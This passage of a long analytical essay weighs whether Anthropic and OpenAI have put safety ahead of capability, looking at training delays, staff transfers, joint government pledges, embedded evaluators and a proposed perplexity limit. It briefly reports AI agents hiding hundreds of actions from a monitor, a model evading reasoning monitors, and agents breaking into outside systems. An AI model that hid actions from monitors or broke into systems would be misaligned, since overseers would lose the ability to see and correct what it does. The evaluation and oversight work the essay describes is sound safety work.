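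Mathur only briefly mentions another change that could require Anthropic to give up more. Anthropic now assesses the effects of significant new algorithms on safety and monitoring before using them in training. Suppose researchers found a method that made a model much stronger but let it reason without writing anything down. A capability-first company would use the method and look for another way to monitor the model. Rejecting it would be excellent evidence that Anthropic's purpose had changed, but there is no public example of Anthropic rejecting such a method so far.

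### How many people moved

The number of people moved means little without the size of the workforce. Anthropic had 5,300 employees on 30 September, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Technical staff made up 56 per cent of the workforce, down from 61 per cent a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. The dates of the two figures may differ slightly, but together they give

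0.56 × 5,300 ≈ 2,970 technical employees.

If "dozens" means 24 to 99 people and "more than 100" means just over 100, then 124 to 199 people are moving, or about 4 to 7 per cent of the technical staff.

The share of capability researchers is probably higher, because those who had already moved came mainly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, while Anthropic's technical staff also includes many people who build products or run its systems. If those three teams had 1,000 people in total, for example, losing 150 would shrink them by 15 per cent. The second group also includes some senior technical leaders, who will be harder to replace.

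The transfers look large relative to the existing safety staff. They could more than double the outside count of 119 from March, but Anthropic called that number too low. The count may also have left out security work, which some of the transferred staff will do.

Anthropic's fast hiring makes the transfers a smaller sacrifice. The company had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and grew by an average of about 208 people a month over the next 21 months. If 56 per cent of them were technical, that is about 116 a month, and one to two months of normal growth could replace everyone who moved. The capability teams would then have lost experience but not headcount. To judge whether safety has gained at their expense, outsiders would need the size of each team before the transfers and again in the spring.

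AI agents complicate the comparison further. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) found that interactive agents were working six times as many hours as employees by August. Financial Express reports that the ratio was 19 to one in the research organisations. The paper concluded that human attention had become the bottleneck, because people cannot read everything their agents produce. If that is right, an experienced researcher who moves to safety takes away human attention, which is much scarcer than working hours. But the agents and the chips they run on do not automatically move too, and the remaining colleagues may direct more of the agents.

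### What six weeks is worth

Amodei defended the length of the delay by comparing it with the gaps between competitors. He said leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (counted as three months in the table) and are generally six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. He had also written in September that slowing down might be very useful if it gained "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels.

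| Period | Length | Six weeks as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between leading US companies | About 3 months | 46% |
| US lead over China | 6 to 12 months | 12 to 23% |
| Extra time Amodei hoped for | 1 to 2 years | 6 to 12% |

The six-week delay is long for a company racing its rivals, but short given the size of the safety problem. Amodei expected to gain the extra year or two through coordination, so it would be unfair to demand all of it from one company. But the comparison with rivals only measures what Anthropic might lose. It cannot show that six weeks is enough to make the next model safe.

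Anthropic had a lead to lose, since Fable 5.2 was ahead of OpenAI's and Google's best public models on one combined index in November. Tech Trenches quotes an October post in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had already probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June. That restriction probably hurt Anthropic more than a six-week delay to a model that customers would not have seen for months anyway, because Mythos was already finished.

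Anthropic can also make up some of the lost time. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), smaller-scale research and development continues inside the company during the delay. Researchers use small pretraining experiments to test data and algorithms before committing to the full run, and six more weeks of these experiments should make that run more efficient.

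Nobody outside Anthropic can measure the benefit, but an example with invented numbers gives an idea of its size. Suppose the full run would have taken 12 weeks, and research makes training three times as efficient each year. Six weeks of research then improves efficiency by a factor of

3^(6/52) ≈ 1.14,

which shortens the run to about 10.6 weeks and recovers 1.4 of the six weeks lost. If AI doubled the speed of that research, efficiency would rise ninefold a year. The run would take about 9.3 weeks, and Anthropic would recover 2.7 weeks, almost half of the delay.

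The true figure may be lower, because some of the people who would do this research have moved to safety work. Anthropic would have made most of these discoveries anyway and used them in a later model, so the delay still sets its research programme back somewhat. But Anthropic could have used the chips intended for the large run for reinforcement learning on its existing models, in which case the delay would mostly have changed which model improved first.

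### The fourteen-day wait

Anthropic describes the 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei calls it a first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The wait is meant to give human researchers time to learn how a new model behaves before it helps build its successor. During the wait, staff may use the new model for safety and security research once Anthropic has found it safe for internal use.

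This is a much better target for a rule than public release. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for 105 days before the public could buy anything comparable, and the wait would have covered the first 14 of those days.

It probably costs very little, though, because researchers can carry on with the previous model. Suppose the previous model makes research 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it twice as fast. Waiting 14 days then costs

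14 × (2 − 1.5) = 7 days

of research at the pace humans would manage alone, which is three and a half days with the new model. The rule would cost more if a new model were far better than the last, and that is also when a wait would be most useful.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the wait hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared Amodei to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow to 50, when the only safe choice is to stop. After reading the second essay, he thought slowing to 85 km/h was a fairer comparison. He then assumed, optimistically, that AI would need six more generations to reach a dangerous level once self-improvement took off, in which case six waits would add only 84 days.

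Häggström is right that 14 days is far too short to settle whether a very capable model is safe. Amodei seems to agree, since he wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend. A short trial can still be useful if Anthropic learns how to enforce it. The exemption is the hard part, because better tests and training environments can serve both safety and capability, and Tech Trenches points out that the company decides for itself what qualifies. It would help if Anthropic published what its staff did with each new model during the wait, including any exceptions it allowed.

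The rule also needs a clear starting date. Companies often keep refining a model after its main training, and it may be useful for research before anyone declares it finished. If the 14 days begin only then, staff could in principle use an earlier version for capability work first.

### Preparing for a law

Anthropic's actions also fit a plan to shape regulation. Amodei wants a law that would require risk assessments before training and internal use, independent testing and audits, embedded evaluators, the longer waiting period, and safety standards that rise with a model's abilities. The law would also let regulators block training, internal use or release. If Congress passed it, Anthropic would already have some of the staff, clusters and procedures it needed, while its rivals might have to assemble them quickly.

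The commercial advantage this would bring does not adequately explain everything Amodei asked for. According to Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, on the thezvi blog, Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas and does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. A company that wanted only a convenient law would have asked for the opposite on both points. Amodei also wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and this warning applies to Anthropic's own delay.

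Anthropic wants the law to require more than it does voluntarily. It will wait 14 days on its own, but would wait 60 to 90 if all developers had to. It decides for itself when its next model may begin training, but would let a regulator decide if its competitors faced the same rule. This is consistent with the policy it adopted in February. Anthropic now gives safety more weight, but how much it will give up for safety still depends on its competitors.

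Anthropic's messages to investors also make it hard to believe that the company has given up capability-first development. Its prospectus, as quoted in Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, described a feedback loop in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, "continuously accelerating our pace of development". Anthropic warned that this process could be a considerable safety risk, but by thezvi's reading it also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve recursive self-improvement.

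### A delay that investors liked

Anthropic first disclosed the delay in that prospectus, on 26 October. According to Tech Trenches, the company wrote that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect the weights from theft. It listed the delay among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. The November essay therefore publicised a decision that was at least five weeks old.

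Tech Trenches takes this as evidence that Anthropic was seeking publicity, since the company presented the same fact as a risk before the listing and as leadership afterwards. The timing can also support Anthropic, because a company that had invented the delay to sell its shares would probably have advertised it before completing its $81 billion offering on 19 November. Publicity is a more plausible motive for the essay than for the delay. However, insiders still had an interest in the share price after the listing, since as many as 303 million restricted securities could become eligible for sale on 15 December, according to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026).

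On the day of the essay, Anthropic's shares rose $14.57, or 15.9 per cent, to close at $106.45, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. It is very hard to say how much the essay contributed. MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes after the close that day, so funds tracking those indexes had to buy the shares. EconoTimes reported that the price had risen about 11 per cent the previous Friday and was up another 3 per cent before trading opened on Monday.

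CFi.CN's *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026) also credits new "buy" recommendations from several banks, and says the essay eased some investors' worries about how carefully Anthropic develops its models. The shares were volatile anyway, having opened at $111.50 on their first day and later fallen below the offer price of $83.

Even the effect of the essay alone would be hard to interpret, because the essay included other news that investors might like. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own, which Claude was helping to build faster. Mynavi News reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during the day as this passage drew attention. Some buyers may have cared much more about the software plan than about the delay.

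If investors did reward the delay, it is weaker evidence that Anthropic made a sacrifice. In the worked illustration, a company waits longer when each week of delay costs it less. If the reward from investors exceeds that cost, even a company that put no weight on safety would want to delay. The share price might rise because investors think the delay lowers the chance of a ruinous accident or a hostile law, but those are also ordinary business reasons to slow down.

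However, Anthropic's managers made the decision before 26 October and could not have known how the market would react in November. Their priorities should be judged by the cost they expected at the time, and they had warned in a legal document that it might be real. The rise will matter more in January, because if Anthropic extends the delay then, it will know that investors took the first one calmly.

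### When the delay might end

Mowshowitz's main objection concerns Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. Amodei did not explain how the company would discover this, or why he thinks safe development is possible. The delayed run has the same problem on a smaller scale. Anthropic will begin when it is satisfied with its security and alignment, but it has not said what test result or level of protection would satisfy it. So if training starts in January, outsiders will not know whether the model's safeguards met a fixed standard or the company had waited as long as it was willing to.

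Safety concerns led Anthropic to postpone training its next model, although Anthropic is still the only source for the original date. The delay set back one model by up to six weeks, and the transfers moved a small but valuable share of technical staff. Anthropic had not published a rule for this delay in advance. The 14-day wait now provides one, and it will first be tested on the next frontier model. No rival has yet clearly made the delay more damaging to Anthropic, and capability research continued on a smaller scale. Anthropic has reordered its priorities in both staffing and timing, which is stronger evidence of change than in most of the earlier cases. It has not replaced capability-first development, because it can still start the run whenever it decides that its safeguards are good enough.

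## Joint promises to governments and outside checks

Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough to start its next training run, and it says it would accept stricter limits if its rivals had to accept them too. A joint promise to a government could help with both problems, because it covers rivals and gives outsiders something to check. The leading developers have made three such promises: commitments to the White House in 2023, the Seoul pledge of 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and a second White House agreement in September 2026.

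### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined a year later. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, protect model weights and report publicly on what their models could and could not do. The White House did not set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept these promises.

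In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two team members separately scored every company on every indicator and agreed 76 per cent of the time. The whole team settled the disagreements.

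The companies averaged 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple scored lowest, meeting four. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, averaged 74 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 per cent.

Companies scored highest, averaging 92 per cent, on marking AI-generated sound and images so that people can tell where they came from. Many got these points automatically because they make no such models, but the eight that do still averaged 84 per cent. Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, where 11 got zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for this area as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another. Only the 17 per cent figure fits their breakdown, in which three companies met two of the three indicators and two met one, for a total of 8 out of a possible 48.

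Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps advertise them. Only Google and Inflection published enough evidence that they had empowered their trust and safety teams. This is roughly what we would expect if companies put capabilities first, keeping the promises that help sales and neglecting the others. But the low score on securing model weights also has a more innocent explanation, since describing defences in detail helps thieves.

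The scoring is also limited to what companies chose to publish, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company that scored zero on a commitment may therefore have kept it in private. Scores can also be too high. OpenAI got the point for advancing AI safety research, although the period covered includes months when, according to Fortune's sources, it was refusing its alignment team's requests for computing power.

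### Seoul and the quality of frameworks

The Seoul pledge is easier to check because its central promise was to publish a document. By late 2025, twelve companies had published one. CSIS counted 20 signatories, so about three in five had kept the most basic part of the promise.

The documents were mostly thin, and Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI gave them a median score of 18 per cent. They calculated that a company matching the best existing framework on every criterion would score 54 per cent.

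| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: what the company does about a risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: which risks it looks for | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis: how it measures risk and how much it accepts | 17% | 39% |

The gap is largest in governance. Companies have the least excuse there, because banks and airlines have had internal auditors for decades, whereas nobody knows how to measure some AI risks well. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail a role like an executive risk officer's.

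The vagueness is a more serious problem than the low scores. Stelling and colleagues concluded that outsiders could not easily use the frameworks to predict a company's decisions or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its promises. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. The Future of Life Institute found fuller frameworks in its summer 2026 index, but some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

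A better framework would not determine how a company behaves. Anthropic had the highest-scoring framework and then withdrew its commitment to pause. It also kept Mythos Preview from the public when its policy did not require this, and framework scores do not count that. The 2026 International AI Safety Report identified the lack of an established way to validate a developer's judgment before release, and even a perfect framework would not fix that. Validation would require someone with access to the company's evidence.

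### The White House Accord

The second White House agreement calls for such a person. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after a summer of incidents in which AI agents had broken into outside systems. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the board oversees the other three layers. This structure is sensible and close to the separation of roles that the European Commission recommends.

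The agreement had no timetable until 3 December, when officials met the companies. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. They also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date.

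The December deadline is easy to meet because a company only has to sign a contract, even if its auditor hasn't examined anything yet. OpenAI and Anthropic already had outside evaluators and board committees for safety, so the Accord may change more at the other signatories.

Nobody can enforce the Accord directly. It creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) treats it as a light-touch alternative to the regulation many people were demanding. The Accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so six companies could hire six auditors who check different things. The companies did agree to meet regularly to develop standards.

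State law may give the promises some indirect force, because a company that falsely claimed to have carried out the Accord might break California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California also showed that it will go to court when it sued OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the attorney general, Rob Bonta, as saying that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI can contest these allegations, but a court, unlike an evaluator invited by the company, can order a company to hand over its records.

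### What Anthropic gave its evaluators

Two weeks before signing the Accord, Anthropic and OpenAI made a stronger promise than the one it contains. In September, Dario Amodei pledged to admit embedded evaluators and said they should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access" to its internal systems.

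Two METR assessments in 2026 went well beyond earlier practice. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, but OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, but decided which private information it could disclose.

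The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report based on anonymous sources, says that as late as 5 October in the negotiations that followed, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators published because they feared evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. That fear is reasonable, but to judge a model's risk, evaluators often need information that companies consider secret. Anthropic said the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

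Ten days later, Anthropic announced terms that came close to Amodei's pledge. Six METR staff received company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

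METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture. The lack of access to architecture could matter for safety, because a model's design may affect how much of its reasoning anyone can read.

Only METR has this access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes two lower tiers of access. In the lowest, the biosecurity group SecureBio is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after that review.

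In September, Anthropic chose Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, and each side expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work, though Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government funds. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers published a letter asking that evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they examine and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Anthropic's payments don't necessarily depend on the findings, but a consultancy with a large contract has a reason not to upset its client.

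METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and it announced in August that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors. METR's published findings are probably the best test of its independence. In early November, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, METR reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year before. The finding alarmed people who worry about AI building its own successors, but it may also have pleased investors, so it is a weaker test than a purely damaging finding would be.

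### What OpenAI gave its evaluators

OpenAI had tried a small version of the idea before either pledge. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to attack OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI received a 61-page report and said it had repaired the flaws that affected its production safeguards, though the evaluators did not verify the repairs. The public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently say what OpenAI had removed from it.

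So the access was useful, and OpenAI acted on what the evaluators found. On 16 November it then signed larger agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, but these still fell well short of Altman's promise. The table uses the terms that thezvi quotes to compare these agreements with Anthropic's.

| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices, with employee-level access | Its own findings, with narrow redactions it may criticise |
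| SecureBio, at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | What Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice (six people, four months) | Two reports, after OpenAI redacts confidential details |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential details |
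| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests (six weeks) | Nothing about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Some findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Under Apollo's terms, for example, OpenAI may redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. The rule on conversations is stricter. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions.

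This protects OpenAI from gossip and mistakes. But employees are most useful to an evaluator when they know something the documents leave out, and then there may be no other way to establish it. Readers might learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

Evaluators also have limited opportunities to hear such things. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen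 the relationships over time.

The choice of what to evaluate is a bigger problem than Slack. As thezvi notes, none of the four evaluators is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI wrote in a footnote that METR's assignment was narrower than METR had proposed, and METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. METR may also assess OpenAI's monitoring, but the two have yet to agree on the scope. The most promising plan is a Transluce follow-up in early 2027 that would include information on how test results affect release decisions. If OpenAI lets Transluce look back far enough, Transluce could find out whether GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra were held to the same standard.

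Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said it was retreating from Altman's pledge. One of them, Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, called the pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. The terms support their claim, even if losing their jobs made them harsher judges of OpenAI, because an OpenAI employee can use Slack and talk to colleagues without prior approval. According to thezvi, OpenAI ostensibly fired them for how they had shared information in an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, they will probably make the remaining staff more careful about what they tell evaluators.

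OpenAI said the agreements supported its commitments under the White House Accord, which is plausible. The Accord commits companies only to having an outsider assess whether their controls work, so the agreements can meet that commitment and still fall short of Altman's promise. Apollo Research wrote on 8 November that embedded evaluators need "persistent, deep access" to check whether a model is scheming, and eight days later it began with a four-month pilot. These projects are a good first step if OpenAI treats them as one, but if they are all it does, it has replaced a general inspection with four separate studies.

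### A shared limit based on perplexity

Evaluators can tell the public what a company is doing, but they cannot order it to stop. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed common standards that might make a company stop. The first principle would limit how much smarter than people AI may become, though the limit could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds.

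Thresholds like these need a measure that works for every company. OpenAI favours using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued for this eight days earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

A language model reads text in tokens and gives a probability to each possible next one. Let *p* be the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Then

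log-perplexity = the average of −ln(*p*) over the whole text,

and a lower number means better predictions. OpenAI's figures are for its own internal code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model at about 0.76 began to solve important open problems in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from

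e^(−0.99) ≈ 37 per cent to e^(−0.76) ≈ 47 per cent.

Pachocki expects more abilities that transform whole fields to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, or at about 50 per cent, but does not know what they will be. This uncertainty is the main argument for using perplexity as a measure. It might show that a model is about to gain an ability that nobody has written a test for, whereas a hacking test can detect only hacking.

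Pachocki concedes that perplexity has four weaknesses. Companies use different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about, and it misses progress after pretraining. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some text is inherently unpredictable.

The last weakness makes it hard to space the thresholds. Suppose a model improves from 0.76 to 0.68. That step eliminates half of the removable error if the floor is 0.60, but only about a sixth if the floor is 0.30, so it could be a huge advance or a modest one. OpenAI expects smaller improvements to bring larger leaps as models approach the floor.

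The most serious weakness of a perplexity limit is probably that it misses later progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. In those years the company taught its models to reason at length, which made them far more capable. A limit on perplexity alone would not have prevented any of that progress, so a company that reached the limit could continue with reinforcement learning.

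The comparison problem looks easier to solve. Microsoft measured its MAI-2 model on OpenAI's data, with permission, and reported 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. It could do this because both companies tokenize text the same way. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested that others could measure prediction per byte of text, which does not depend on tokenization. They would still need a common dataset that no company had trained on, and someone to check the scores.

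OpenAI gave something up by publishing its scores, which show competitors how quickly its pretraining is improving. But the proposal is still far from a rule, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki named neither a first threshold nor a date. OpenAI wants the conditions for passing the first threshold to focus on how well people can monitor a model, and Pachocki's example of a sufficient advance is a successor to the monitors that read a model's reasoning. Yet five days before his essay, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which in some tests evaded such monitors better than its predecessor did.

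Anthropic had not published comparable scores by late November. This may have been for legal reasons, since thezvi notes that rules on new share listings restricted what the company could say until 14 December.

### Whether rivals have to be bound first

OpenAI argues that common standards are needed because the more careful company falls behind without them, and it cites how its September pause set it back. Anthropic had used a similar argument in February to justify dropping its commitment to pause.

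The worked illustration supports part of this argument. A strong rival gave the trading company more to lose by waiting, which cut its wait from 23.0 weeks to 13.9. If a common rule held the rival back, the company would wait about nine weeks longer, so a shared rule can do a lot of good even when companies' priorities stay the same.

The company with a fixed gate waited 23.0 weeks in both cases. So a company that says it can wait only if its rivals do is saying that it trades safety against speed. The one good reply is Anthropic's point that if a more careful developer fell behind, less careful companies would set the pace. But a developer acting on this belief would behave much like an ordinary competitor, so outsiders would have to take its motives on trust.

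The companies' conduct also shows that "cannot" is too strong. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September without any common rule. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off the market for nine weeks and later postponed a training run unilaterally. These delays lasted only weeks, and a company might not survive a two-year delay if its rivals did not pause too. The argument therefore explains why companies do not pause for long much better than it shows that they cannot pause at all.

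The argument that competition holds companies back is weakest on outside checks. Anthropic gave METR employee-level access while competing with OpenAI, so competition did not prevent OpenAI from offering something similar. Every practice counted in the 54 per cent ceiling was already in some company's framework. Adopting all of them would be a greater burden than adopting any one, but internal audits and a clear statement of who decides would hardly slow a company's research.

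A common rule would also need checks inside every company, because each would worry that the others were cheating. Embedded evaluators could do this checking if they were free to report broken promises, but none of the agreements OpenAI has signed so far gives an evaluator that job. The Accord also covers six American companies, and if a limit left out Chinese developers, its members would have a reason to abandon it as soon as those developers caught up.

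No joint promise is known to have stopped a training run or a release. So far the companies have given up mostly staff time and some secrecy. They made the 2023 and Seoul promises before the incidents of 2026, but the Accord and the pledges on evaluators came after them. Within ten weeks, OpenAI had fallen short of Altman's pledge when it had to decide what outsiders could see, whereas Anthropic largely kept Amodei's with one evaluator. Capability work continued throughout, and the proposed limit on perplexity would not restrict reinforcement learning unless other tests covered it. Anthropic's agreement with METR is good evidence of reordering, because the company gave up some control over what the public learns about it. OpenAI's agreements are weaker evidence. The Accord's first deadline had not arrived by early December.
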